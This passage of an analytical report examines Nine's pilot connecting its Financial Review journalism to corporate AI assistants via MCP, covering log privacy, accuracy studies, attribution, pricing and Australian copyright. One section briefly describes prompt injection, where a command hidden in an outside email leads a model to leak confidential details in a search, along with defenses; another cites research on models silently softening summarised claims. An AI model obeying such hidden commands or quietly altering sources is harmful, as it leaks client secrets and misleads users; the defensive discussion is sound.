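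Bloomberg's clients had a similar problem in 2013. Goldman Sachs complained after a Bloomberg reporter in Hong Kong asked about a partner's employment status and mentioned that the person hadn't logged on to the company's terminal for some time. Carrier Management (2013) reported that Bloomberg had let journalists see when customers last logged in, and how often they used messaging or looked up broad categories such as equities or bonds. The International Business Times reported that an external review found journalists had used log-in and contact details for reporting, but praised the company's existing policies on client data.

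An MCP log could hold much more than those journalists saw. A search for "Acme Mining takeover" names the target, while a record that somebody looked up equities reveals little. There is no sign that Nine's reporters can see clients' searches. In Lagonsin's report, Nine discusses secure access, attribution and intellectual property, but not logging or the confidentiality of searches. Its contracts or privacy terms may cover both, and a bank's lawyers would want to check before connecting.

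WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg Under Fire for Terminal Breaches* reports that Bloomberg responded by limiting reporters to the customer information that clients themselves could see and making a senior executive responsible for client data. City AM's *Bloomberg steps up privacy reforms* adds that it closed certain screens to journalists and expanded its privacy training. Nine could similarly keep its MCP logs where newsroom staff can't open them, and delete the search terms after a few weeks. Its contracts could restrict the use of logs to billing, security and fault-finding, and even charging by use requires only a count of requests, not their wording.

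The bank could also hide its interest in Acme by having its assistant request all the month's coverage of copper mining from Nine and pick out the Acme articles internally, though this takes more processing. Or it could take a complete feed of articles through the API and search its own copy. Nine would then learn nothing about the bank's interests, but the licence would have to allow storage.

### Stolen tokens and hostile text

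The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, reports several critical security flaws in MCP software and related AI agents, as well as data leaks.

Anyone who steals an access token can make requests that look legitimate. The specification therefore requires that tokens be stored securely and connections to the login service be encrypted, and it recommends that tokens expire quickly. *Security Best Practices* also advises servers to start with few permissions and add more only when a task needs them. For a news archive, one stolen token should do modest damage, less than stolen access to the log would. With a properly limited token, the thief could read articles at the bank's expense but could not change anything.

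Hostile text is harder to stop because a language model processes articles and its user's instructions as the same kind of material. Someone could hide a command in a document, and the model might follow it. Edited news stories are unlikely to contain such commands, but a server that also returned readers' comments would carry more risk. The bank's other sources could contain them too. For example, a command hidden in an outside email could lead the model to put confidential details into a search, which the assistant would then send to Nine.

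The specification requires servers to clean up what their tools return, and recommends that assistants check results before giving them to the model. These checks can strip out hidden code, but they can't reliably recognise every sentence that a model might take as an order, so it also matters that assistants ask the user before any sensitive action, as recommended. A bank could also keep its most confidential files out of any assistant that can send searches to outside servers.

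## Accuracy, attribution and control once the article is in the assistant

Nine's server has no further role in the answer once it has sent the bank's assistant the five articles about Acme Mining. The language model then writes the answer, and the bank's systems may keep the text. Two claims in Lagonsin's report depend on this stage. Stanton claims that good source material makes AI tools more reliable, and Nine claims that its journalism stays identifiable and protected. Nine has published no test of either claim, but others have tested how assistants handle news.

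### The broadcasters' study of 2025

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They told each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

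The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. In these, the cited page did not support the statement, or the assistant gave no source or an unverifiable one. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked necessary context. Some answers had more than one of these problems.

The 20% figure comes closer to measuring how often assistants get the news wrong than the 45% that people often quote. Google's Gemini raised the 45% figure because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 24% or less for the others. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%. The raters worked for the broadcasters whose reporting was being used, so they were good at spotting misuse of it but had an interest in the result.

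The BBC had run a smaller study six months earlier. On its questions alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies, even though the first used mostly paid versions of the assistants and the second used free ones.

### How an accurate article becomes a wrong answer

Suppose the *Financial Review* reports that Acme may sell its smelter if the copper price keeps falling. An answer that Acme is selling its smelter leaves out the condition and most of the meaning. The broadcasters found many small changes of this kind. For example, Gemini's answer to the BBC was that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them.

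A model that reads several articles can also link unrelated facts. If Acme's finance director resigned on 12 November and the company cut its forecast on 24 November, the answer may imply that one event caused the other. Copilot, for example, implied that Elon Musk had left his post as an adviser to President Trump because of the argument over whether he had made a Nazi salute. Developing stories are especially risky because each article may carry a different figure. When the broadcasters asked how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, 47% of the answers had significant problems other than sourcing.

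Some articles were accurate when published but are now out of date. Copilot's answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing a BBC article from 2006. This mistake is easier to make with a deep archive. Nine can reduce the risk by sending a date with every article and listing the newest first.

Newspapers print columnists' guesses alongside news, and a model that receives only the text may present a guess as something the *Financial Review* reported. Gemini once used a satirical Radio France segment to answer a serious question. This kind of error may be becoming less common, since significant problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3% between the two rounds of BBC tests. Nine could help by labelling each item as news or opinion.

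Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had a significant error in a quote. Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. The bank could catch this error quite easily, because its assistant already has the article and ordinary software can check whether the quoted words appear in it.

### Tests of newer assistants

AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six assistants over 14 days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from the same day's BBC reports in six languages. The average score was 88%, and four of the assistants passed 90%. On one later day the researchers also asked the questions without the answer options, and the average fell from 87% to about 71%. People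 who type open questions should therefore expect more errors than the multiple-choice scores suggest.

Their analysis of 1,497 wrong answers partly supports Nine. In 71.5% of them, the assistant failed to find the right source. Errors in using what it had found were much rarer, at 289 in 12,600 answers, or 2.3%. These were misreadings, facts attached to the wrong person, confused dates, dropped qualifications and cases in which the model overrode its evidence. But a multiple-choice test hides many of these errors, such as leaving out "may", because the model doesn't have to write its answer in its own words.

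The researchers also turned off web search, and scores on the North American questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Current text clearly helps, but it doesn't always have to come from the original publisher. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90% of the questions correctly without ever citing the BBC, because other sites carried the same facts. Nine's service should therefore help most with stories that nobody else has, such as an exclusive about Acme's board, and least with announcements that every business site covers.

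Mistakes in the question caused more trouble. When Suzgun and colleagues planted a small factual error in each question, four models that normally scored between 88% and 96% fell to between 19% and 70%. An analyst who asks why Acme's chairman resigned, when in fact the finance director did, may get an explanation of a resignation that never happened.

A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had a more encouraging result. They put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). A widely publicised falsehood is probably easier to catch than an error about one mining executive.

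*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports the most awkward result for Nine. In May 2026, the researchers gave four models 3,135 prompts on political topics, with web search available, and checked the claims in each answer.

| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Share of claims that were false | Source quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 0.85% | 74.3 |
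| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 3.07% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 4.30% | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 3.62% | 73.7 |

Claude cited the best sources, but two in five of its answers contained a false claim, while GPT-5.5 cited weaker sources and was the most accurate. This ranking is somewhat uncertain because the AI judge that checked the claims ran partly on GPT-5.5, which was therefore used to grade its own answers. Human experts also often disagreed about which claims were false, and the source scores were fairly close. Even so, a link to a good newspaper is weak evidence that the sentence next to it is true.

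### Tests that supply the source text

Those studies let assistants search the web. The pilot is closer to tests in which researchers give a model a document and check whether its answer contains only information from that document.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google test of whether a document supports everything in a model's answer. The best model, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%, while GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest. A true fact that the model adds from its training counts against it, so the scores make misleading answers look more common than they are. Companies have since released stronger models, but newer models don't always stay closer to the source. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5.

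A model can also find the right document and then answer without using it. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested models on scientific questions. GPT-5.5 was good at picking out the relevant documents from a mixed set, but both it and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote their answers mostly from what they had learned in training. A system with extra steps to correct its retrieval and citations kept closer to the documents, although it ranked lower on the official measures. For the bank, an answer written from training would mean a briefing that links to this month's *Financial Review* but contains last year's facts about Acme.

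*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that silently correct or soften claims when they summarise documents. It attributes this to alignment training, in which developers teach a model how to behave. By its standard, a faithful summary must be as firm as the document, so if the document says that a study "confirmed" something, the summary can't weaken that claim. Such changes could do harm in news summaries, because a model may mistake an accurate report of a surprising event for an error if the event happened after its training ended.

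Accuracy also depends on the choice of model. *GRACE* (2026) measures how often the steps in a model's reasoning depart from the text it received. The rate averaged 23.8% for three downloadable models with 27 to 35 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) and 43.7% for five with 7 to 14 billion. A bank that runs a small model on its own machines for privacy may therefore lose accuracy.

### How far the results apply to a company connection

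None of these studies tested a licensed news service inside a company's own assistant. The bank's assistant would receive text from a known publisher, in English, with a date and a working link. It might also run on a stronger model than the free assistants of 2025. The sourcing problems that dominated the broadcasters' study should therefore be much rarer. Searches can still fail in the ways described earlier. The same kinds of model still write the answers, so they will continue to drop conditions and merge separate events.

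Even a low error rate adds up in a long answer. If 2% of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, a briefing on Acme with 14 claims has about a 75% chance (0.98¹⁴) of being entirely correct, so about one such briefing in four would contain a mistake.

Stanton's claim holds in a modest form, because a model with Nine's articles has facts it would otherwise lack. Nine could work with its test clients to measure how much the connection improves answers. It could put 200 business questions to the same assistant with and without the connection, let the assistant search the web both times, and have journalists mark the answers without knowing which was which. The questions should stay secret so that developers can't train models on them. Vectara, an AI software company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarise articles, keeps the articles it uses private.

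### What the server can send and what the assistant shows

Nine controls what its server sends, and could add the masthead and the time of the latest correction to the separate fields for headline, author, date and link. The specification also lets a server mark content as intended for the user, the model or both. But the specification doesn't require an assistant to display any of this. The company that makes the assistant decides whether to show the link and in what form, such as a footnote or a button.

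In the Copilot agreement, Nine could settle attribution with one company, and Maguire told Mediaweek that Microsoft was "committed to attribution of sources". The MCP pilot may involve a different assistant for every client. Nine can require links in each contract, but a bank that licenses its assistant from a vendor may have little control over what the assistant displays. The EBU study called for an agreed citation format with prominent links to the original, which MCP doesn't provide.

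In the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, assistants gave at least one web address in 85% to 98% of answers, but those that cited most often weren't reliably the most accurate. A year earlier, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news. MCP should prevent invented addresses if the assistant copies the link from its field instead of having the model write it.

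It is harder to stop an assistant from citing a real article for a claim the article doesn't support. ChatGPT cited a BBC article for the statement that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration. According to the article, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who checked the answer called it unfair to the police and expected such an error to lead to a complaint. Nine could face similar complaints from companies its business pages cover. It could ask clients to use assistants that link each sentence to the passage behind it, so readers can check it quickly.

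Being named in an AI answer carries a risk for Nine, because its reputation would be attached to text that its editors never see. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that links people's trust in AI answers to the news brands the answers cite. In BBC research mentioned in the EBU report, 42% of adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

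Proof that a text came from Nine is harder to preserve than Nine's name. Nine could attach a digital signature to each article, a code that lets the bank's software confirm that the text came from Nine and is unchanged. The check fails if even one character changes, so it can verify the delivered article but not a summary of it. The bank can at most keep the signed original next to the answer.

### Whether readers follow the links

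Few people seem to check AI answers against their sources. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The figure is self-reported and covers the general public. An analyst about to recommend a share purchase has more reason to open the article, and her employer's subscription should get her past the paywall.

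If she doesn't, she sees little of what helps a newspaper reader judge how far to trust a story. Luis Jiménez of the EBU complained in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Agents Are Coming for News* points out that publishers can't see who reads an AI summary or what they do with it. The MCP server's log gives Nine some of this information, and Nine could learn more by adding a code to each link so that its website can count visits from clients' assistants. If Nine delivered 10,000 articles to a bank and the bank's staff opened 50 of them on Nine's website, it would know that they were relying almost entirely on the model's version.

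### Where the text goes next

Copies of the articles can spread without anyone meaning to break the licence. The assistant saves the analyst's conversation, perhaps with the five articles inside it. It may also keep a cache, a temporary store that saves it from fetching the same article twice. If the bank indexes saved conversations for its internal search, a colleague in a department without access to Nine may find the text. The analyst may also paste part of the answer into a report for outside investors. If another company hosts the assistant, that company's computers hold copies too.

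| Where the text ends up | What technology can do | What the contract has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | The bank can delete them after a set time | Set the time limit |
| Cache | Nine can send an expiry time with each article | Oblige the bank to respect it |
| Internal search | The bank can exclude Nine's text or limit who sees it | Forbid indexing, or allow it for a fee |
| Reports to outsiders | Software can flag long passages that match an article | Limit quotation and require credit |
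| Model training | Nine can cap the number of articles it delivers | Forbid training |

Nine's only firm technical control is that its server can refuse the next request. The other measures depend on the bank's systems and its willingness to use them, although copyright law may give Nine some protection beyond the contract. Subscribers could always print an article or paste it into an email, but an assistant copies articles automatically and at a much larger scale.

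Nine could protect its archive by sending short extracts, which limit what a client can store, but extracts can leave out a company's denial. Full text with a cap on volume seems better for a service that Nine markets as reliable.

Checking that clients keep to the terms is difficult, because Nine's log records nothing after an article is delivered. A contract could give Nine the right to inspect a sample of answers, but a client such as a bank would hesitate to show a media company what its analysts are working on. An independent auditor could inspect the answers instead, or Nine could supply test questions that reveal nothing about the bank's business. A newspaper can't plant false facts in its articles to catch copiers, as mapmakers did by drawing streets that didn't exist, so it has to rely more on audits.

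### Corrections and withdrawn articles

Suppose the *Financial Review* reports at 6 am that Acme has cut its copper forecast by 40%. The analyst asks her question at 9 am, and the paper corrects the figure to 14% at noon. A new conversation would then get the corrected version, but the old article is still in the model's input in her original one, and nothing in particular would prompt the model to request it again. If she asks a follow-up question there, the model will probably repeat the 40% figure. A copy of the old article in the bank's internal search could mislead other people for months.

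Publishing the right information doesn't guarantee that assistants will use it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity wrote about the claims. Those models were drawing on the open web, whereas Nine has the advantage of knowing exactly which organisations received a faulty article.

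When an article changes, Nine could use its log to alert the organisations that received the old version. The log would need to keep only the article's number, the organisation and the time of delivery, so Nine could still delete the search terms early. MCP also has an optional notice that a resource has changed, but this works only if Nine offers its articles as resources and the organisation's assistant asks for such notices. The organisation would then have to find the answers that relied on the old version, which is practical only if its system records the article number with each answer.

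Nine has to withdraw some articles entirely, for example after a court order or a settled defamation claim. It can remove an article from its own server within minutes, but it can't delete copies from the bank's saved chats. The contract could require the bank to delete those copies within a few days of a notice. Financial firms may have a legal duty to keep certain business records for years, so the clause would need an exception for a locked archive that the assistant can't search. A report that the analyst has already emailed to investors can't be recalled, so the bank would have to send them the correction itself.

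## How Nine sells journalism for use with AI

Nine was selling journalism for use in AI systems before the pilot began. In February 2026 Stanton told analysts that two Australian companies had licensed its content for their own systems, with "a lot more opportunities to come", according to AdNews' *Nine is doing AI content deals with companies* (2026). By August Nine was reporting further deals, but it gave no total. Nine Entertainment's *Appendix 4E and FY26 Annual Report* (2026) says the licensees include leaders in banking and mining, which mainly use *The Australian Financial Review* to ground their in-house language models. The Copilot agreement came in July and the pilot in November. AI features for individual subscribers are still to come.

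### Who uses the journalism and who pays

| Route | Who asks the questions | Who pays Nine | Whose product they use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house licences | Staff of the licensed company | The company | The company's own AI system |
| Copilot agreement | Anyone who uses Copilot | Microsoft | Microsoft's |
| MCP pilot | Staff of business subscribers | The subscriber | The subscriber's chosen assistant |
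| Planned consumer features | Individual subscribers | Presumably the subscribers | Presumably Nine's |

The in-house licences and the pilot are much the same commercially, since in both an organisation pays Nine so that its staff can query the journalism using AI. The main difference is that the pilot uses a standard connection, the Model Context Protocol. Companies that already hold a licence would be obvious candidates for the test group, though Nine hasn't said whether it includes any.

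The Copilot agreement gives Nine one very large buyer but no contract with the people who read the answers. The price is undisclosed, as AdNews noted in July. Nine has lost this kind of income before. Its publishing revenue fell by 6% in the year to June 2025, partly because Meta, the owner of Facebook, had stopped paying for news, according to Pash (2025), in *The ‘under-appreciated’ part of Nine*. Fifty corporate licences would take more work to sell than one platform deal, but losing any one of those clients would do less damage.

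In the pilot, Nine deals directly with the bank but loses some contact with the analysts who read its journalism, because they work in the bank's assistant when before they might have opened the *Financial Review* website.

Subscribers who use AI features on Nine's own sites still see the byline, the headline next to it and the advertisements. The mastheads already use AI to turn articles into audio and to let readers search by meaning instead of exact words, according to the annual report.

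The Copilot agreement may also compete with the pilot. It lets Copilot draw on paywalled text for people who don't subscribe, and many companies already give their staff Copilot. Microsoft referred in its announcement to "millions of Microsoft Copilot users" without distinguishing the free version from the one employers buy. If the agreement covers both, some of Nine's business clients already get summaries of its journalism at no extra cost. The pilot would then have to offer them something better, such as full articles, a deeper archive or more reliable searches.

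### The subscription business

All of these routes depend on a paywall. A company has little reason to license articles that its staff can read for nothing.

The *Financial Review*, then owned by Fairfax, put up a hard paywall in 2006, four years before *The Times* of London, according to Mumbrella. *The Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age* introduced paywalls in 2013 but let everyone read 30 articles a month, which Maguire said "essentially made those websites free for everybody". Readers could also reset the count by clearing their browser's stored data. After Fairfax merged with Nine in 2018, Nine cut the allowance to 10 articles.

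In 2023, as an experiment, Nine locked a series about China by the columnist Peter Hartcher so that only subscribers could read any of it. The results were good enough that by 2025 the two papers were locking about 40% of their articles. Nine also raised prices at the city papers and the *Financial Review* in three successive years, after an entry-level subscription to the *Herald* had cost A$3.50 a week for ten years. Maguire said cancellations had stayed low enough for the increases to pay off.

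She also told the 2025 conference that Nine "can't just keep jacking up the prices and hoping for the best", and asked where else growth in subscriber revenue would come from. Her answers included winning back former subscribers, who already made up a large share of new sign-ups. They also included Campus Access, the licence for whole universities, which reaches tens of thousands of students who might form a reading habit and pay for a subscription after they graduate.

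A year later Nine still depended on getting more money from each subscriber. Added subscribers contributed only about one percentage point of the 15% growth in digital subscription revenue in the year to June 2026. Price rises probably explain most of the rest, although average revenue also goes up when people move from an introductory offer to the full price. Selling AI access to organisations that already subscribe could be another answer to Maguire's question. It could also amount to a price rise, if clients pay more for journalism they were already buying.

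### Which growth rates can be compared

Nine's filings include several easily confused growth rates for the same year. The 15% rate covers only the mastheads' digital subscriptions. The 12% rate, in Nine Entertainment's *Nine reports revenue and profit growth in FY26* (2026), also includes the streaming service Stan. The 11% rate combines the mastheads' digital subscriptions with licensing.

Nine reported that digital subscription revenue grew 7% in the September 2026 quarter from the same quarter a year earlier, which can be compared with the full-year figure of 15%. Growth was in the mid-teens in the September 2025 quarter, according to The Motley Fool's *Nine Entertainment flags digital growth and more cost cuts in FY26 update* (2025), and 15% in the March 2026 quarter, according to Capital Brief's *Nine Entertainment posts Q3 revenue growth but flags softer outlook*. Given the full-year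 figure, growth in the June quarter can't have been very different. Growth therefore seems to have slowed abruptly, from about 15% to 7% between one quarter and the next.

In August, Nine forecast growth in the mid single digits for the September quarter, so 7% was slightly better than it expected. It hasn't explained why growth slowed. The latest price rise may have been smaller than the previous one, or come later in the year, in which case growth could recover without any change in demand. If readers have instead started to resist higher prices, Nine has more reason to want a new product for business clients.

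### Is digital publishing past its inflection point?

Stanton said digital publishing had moved "firmly" past the "inflection point", but he didn't define the term. In its February half-year results, Nine Entertainment (2026) had tied the "inflexion point" to growth in the mastheads' digital revenue exceeding the decline in print. Readers can check this against the division's revenue breakdown in the August investor presentation (Nine Entertainment, 2026).

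| Revenue, A$ million | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastheads, digital | 253.3 | 276.1 | +22.8 |
| Mastheads, print | 195.8 | 184.2 | −11.6 |
| Other sites, digital | 69.4 | 57.2 | −12.2 |
| All publishing | 518.5 | 517.5 | −1.0 |

Nine's mastheads gained almost twice as much in digital revenue as they lost in print. Across the whole publishing division, however, digital revenue rose by only A$10.6 million, while print revenue fell by A$11.6 million. The division also includes nine.com.au, a free news site, and Drive, a car marketplace, whose combined revenue fell by more than print revenue did. Drive's revenue grew by 27%, so the decline came from nine.com.au, which Nine relaunched in June. A better year there would be enough for the division's digital growth to exceed its print decline. The division's profit before interest, tax, depreciation and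 amortisation fell by 3% to A$149.9 million.

The mastheads also differ in how much they rely on print. Pash reports that 73% of the *Financial Review*'s revenue was digital in late 2025, compared with 41% for the city papers. The *Herald* and *The Age* still earned most of their money from print, including print advertising. According to Gray (2026), in *Nine starts new round of job cuts*, Nine cut about thirty publishing jobs in July 2026. The cuts fell on print operations and spared the *Financial Review*.

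The word "firmly" in Stanton's claim is doubtful. If digital subscriptions grew by 7% for a full year, they would add at most A$15 million, and probably closer to A$12 million because the published figure also includes licensing. Print lost A$11.6 million last year. At that pace, the mastheads' digital growth would roughly offset the print decline, with little left over.

Passing the point is also a poor guide to profit. The mastheads' profit rose by A$6.3 million, or 4%, in a year when lower provisions for defamation cases saved the publishing division A$4 million. Pash quotes analysts at the investment bank UBS, who expected the market to wait for sustained double-digit profit growth from Nine's digital and publishing businesses.

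### How much AI brings in

Nine doesn't report its AI income separately. It includes payments from the corporate licensees in a line called "subscription and licensing", which came to A$215.6 million for the mastheads' digital business in the year to June 2026. Most of that came from subscriptions. Google's payments for news, which began before the AI deals, are presumably included too.

Licensing seems to bring in at least A$47 million, give or take A$5 million for rounding, based on the published growth rates. The combined line grew by A$22 million. If all of that came from subscriptions, which grew by 15%, they started at about A$147 million, leaving about A$47 million for licensing. The investor presentation reports that licensing grew as well, so subscriptions must have started from a smaller base and licensing from a larger one. This estimate assumes that Nine calculates its 15% on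 the same subscriptions that it counts in the combined line.

AI deals were probably a small part of this. Nine had disclosed only two corporate licences by February, and it announced the Copilot agreement three days after the financial year ended.

More surprisingly, Nine based its profit forecast for the current year on licensing revenue at about last year's level, even though the annual report calls AI licensing a "new, high-margin revenue stream" and the Copilot agreement should contribute for almost the whole year. Perhaps the new deals are modest, or they replace older ones that are running down. Nine may also have cautiously left out uncertain income. It made the forecast before it announced the pilot, and if the service launches commercially in early 2027, it could earn money for only a few months of the financial year.

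### What lost subscriptions would cost

An AI connection can bring in new money and still leave Nine worse off if clients cancel subscriptions. Suppose a client with 200 staff subscriptions at A$600 a year each connects its AI assistant to Nine's server. At the next renewal, it cancels 50 subscriptions because those staff now get what they need from the assistant. Nine loses A$30,000 a year and has to earn that much from the connection to break even. If Nine charged 10 cents for each article retrieved, that would take 300,000 retrievals a year.

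The 300,000 retrievals are fewer than they sound. If a typical question retrieves five articles, as the analyst's did, they cover 60,000 questions, or 1.2 per working day for each of the 200 staff. An automated agent that fetched four articles on each of 300 borrowers every working night could use them all in a year.

Nine could also charge a flat fee or a fee per user. The three prices in this table are invented too, and each would bring in A$30,000 in the middle case.

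| Use in a year | Flat fee of A$30,000 | A$150 per user | 10 cents per retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 staff, 60,000 retrievals | A$30,000 | A$12,000 | A$6,000 |
| 200 staff, 300,000 retrievals | A$30,000 | A$30,000 | A$30,000 |
| 200 staff and several agents, 1.5 million retrievals | A$30,000 | A$30,000 | A$150,000 |

A flat fee is the easiest to sell, because the client knows the bill in advance and Nine doesn't need detailed usage records to calculate it. But the fee stays the same however many subscriptions the client cancels. If the client cancelled half of its 200 subscriptions, Nine would lose A$60,000 in subscription revenue and recover half of that through the fee.

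Office software is often sold per user, and Maguire's comparison with "a leading SaaS platform" hints at this model. The break-even fee equals the subscription price multiplied by the share of subscriptions that the client cancels. It is A$150 if the client cancels a quarter of them and A$300 if it cancels half. The weakness of charging per user is that, if an agent counts as one user, a client could save a lot of money by sending every question through it.

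Metering protects Nine best against cancellations, because metered income is highest where staff use the assistant heavily, which is also where they are most likely to give up their subscriptions. But clients dislike bills they can't predict, and a cautious one would tell its assistant to retrieve as little as possible. An assistant that reads five articles out of 14 to save 90 cents may miss the one that matters, which is a problem for a service that Nine sells as reliable. The contract would also have to define a retrieval. A search that returns only headlines might be free, and a client that keeps temporary copies might pay once for an article that its staff use fifty times.

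A mixture would probably work better than any of these alone. The client could pay a base fee that covers, say, 200,000 retrievals, and a lower price for each retrieval above that. Nine could also require the client to keep its 200 subscriptions while the connection is in use. That would protect the A$120,000 until the next renewal, when a client whose staff rarely open the website would be in a good position to ask for a discount.

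Nine could instead include the connection in existing contracts at no extra charge. That would encourage clients to try it, but the company has regretted free access before. Maguire said the generous allowance on the *Herald* and *The Age* trained "millions of people" to expect expensive journalism for nothing. Corporate clients who get the connection free in 2027 may be just as reluctant to pay for it in 2028.

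### Stronger relationships or fewer subscriptions

The first argument for the pilot is that Nine could earn money from people who don't subscribe now. The invented client might employ another 2,000 people who need the *Financial Review* a few times a year, too seldom to justify a A$600 subscription. If the connection served them for A$15 each, it would earn A$30,000, enough by itself to cover the cancellations.

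A connection can also make a client less likely to leave. Once the bank's credit team has built its morning briefing on Nine's articles, cancelling in a bad year is harder than cancelling a newspaper subscription, because somebody would have to rebuild the briefing. Nine describes a similar aim in its annual report, to integrate the journalism into the "established workflows" of Australian companies, and expects this business to grow. POLITICO has likewise started its MCP test with existing subscribers, according to Editor and Publisher.

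Some staff would also stop reading the papers whatever Nine did. They can already ask an assistant that searches the open web, and Nine earns nothing when they do. Mediaweek's *Nine CEO warns AI threat is reaching D-Day for Australian journalism* reported Stanton's more general complaint to shareholders: "We're paying for journalism, but the revenue is flowing elsewhere." The break-even calculation should therefore count only the cancellations that the connection causes. If 20 of the 50 lost subscribers would have left anyway, Nine needs to earn A$18,000 from the connection to break even, instead of A$30,000.

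The case against selling this access is that an AI's answer can replace reading the newspaper. An analyst who gets the facts from five articles in one paragraph has less reason to open the site, and people who don't open it see no advertising and don't come across stories they weren't looking for. Nine's plan for students relies on a reading habit that an assistant could undo among staff at their future employers, who might then question why they pay for 200 subscriptions that few people use.

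The protocol could also make Nine easier to replace, because every other publisher that adopts it becomes just as simple to connect. A bank could add a rival's server in an afternoon, compare the answers for a month and drop the more expensive service. Corporate purchasing departments are readier to switch like this than people who have read the same paper for twenty years. In 2025 Maguire asked what would be scarce "in a world where everyone can afford 10,000 writers", and her answer was trust in Nine's newsrooms and mastheads, but a footnote naming Nine does little to convey that trust.

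The risk is greatest for news that several outlets carry, such as a company's profit announcement, which the stock exchange publishes free. The *Financial Review*'s exclusives, its reporting on private companies and its decades-long archive of Australian business are much harder to replace. Nine Entertainment is working to fully digitise its publishing archives, which would give clients something a new competitor couldn't copy.

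The pilot looks promising for the *Financial Review* and less certain for the other four titles. Corporate licensees already favour the *Financial Review*, and its readers use it for work, so their employers have a reason to pay for better access. It also has the most to lose if AI assistants replace its subscriptions, because business readers are the most likely to have an assistant. Nine will get its first real evidence when the test clients' subscriptions come up for renewal. It should compare how many subscriptions they keep, and the price they pay for each, with the figures for similar clients that had no MCP connection.

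## What Australian law requires of companies that use news in AI tools

A client's fee buys access to Nine's journalism, much of which is behind a login, and permission to copy it. The value of that permission depends on what the client could lawfully copy without paying, which its lawyers may ask about when the contract comes up for renewal. Australian courts have barely begun to apply the relevant copyright rules to AI.

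### What copyright protects in a news story

The Copyright Agency's *Copyright Governance* (2026) explains that copyright doesn't cover ideas or "pure information". If the *Financial Review* reports that Acme Mining has cut its copper forecast by 14%, anyone may repeat that fact. The Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees for 40,000 members in publishing, media and other fields, sells the licences it recommends, so its reading of the law tends to be cautious.

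Nine lost a case on this rule in 2009, when the High Court in *IceTV v Nine Network* let a rival television guide use programme times and titles that came from Nine's schedules. A year later the Federal Court rejected a claim by Fairfax over another company's reuse of *Financial Review* headlines.

Copyright protects the wording of an article. Section 31 of the Copyright Act 1968 gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work and communicate it to the public. Under section 36, a person infringes by doing either in Australia without a licence, or by authorising someone else to do so. Copying a substantial part of the work is enough to infringe.

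An analyst can read an article and write down the facts without copying the text, but an AI assistant has to copy the article before its model can summarise it. The bank could need permission for that copy even if the assistant's answer contains nothing that copyright protects.

Australian copyright law has "fair dealing" exceptions for listed purposes, which include research or study, criticism or review, reporting the news and legal advice, but not AI. The use must serve one of those purposes and also be fair. Australia has no general fair use exception like the one American courts apply.

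### Training a model

A developer that trains a model on Nine's archive copies thousands of whole articles. The closest copyright exception is for research or study, but a company building a commercial product would struggle to qualify. No Australian court appears to have decided whether the exception covers such training.

The place of training also matters, because section 36 covers acts done in Australia. If a developer copies the articles to computers in the United States, American law mainly governs that copying. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to run its Claude models at a planned data centre in Queensland, but not to train them there unless the law changes.

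In a 2024 submission to a Senate committee, Nine accused Google and Meta of scraping its mastheads and other websites (using software to copy web pages in bulk) without permission to train AI models, according to Capital Brief's *Nine accused Google, Meta of scraping its content for AI models*. Nine was gathering evidence of this while holding early talks about a possible AI licensing deal, so the accusation also helped its bargaining position. A court would need proof of what each company copied and where, which is hard for a publisher to obtain.

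An ordinary subscription gives a company no right to train a model. Neither does the Copyright Agency's collective licence for businesses, which covers many publishers' work for a single fee.

### Retrieving an article to answer a question

In the pilot, Nine's contract can give the bank permission for each copy its assistant makes of a Nine article. The legal position is less clear if the assistant finds the same article on the open web.

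The bank could argue that the analyst is doing research. Under section 40 of the Act, copying an article from a periodical for research is fair, and so is copying several articles from one issue for the same research. That could cover the analyst's five articles about Acme. But a court would first have to accept that her work counts as research, and then decide whether she or the assistant's supplier made the copies.

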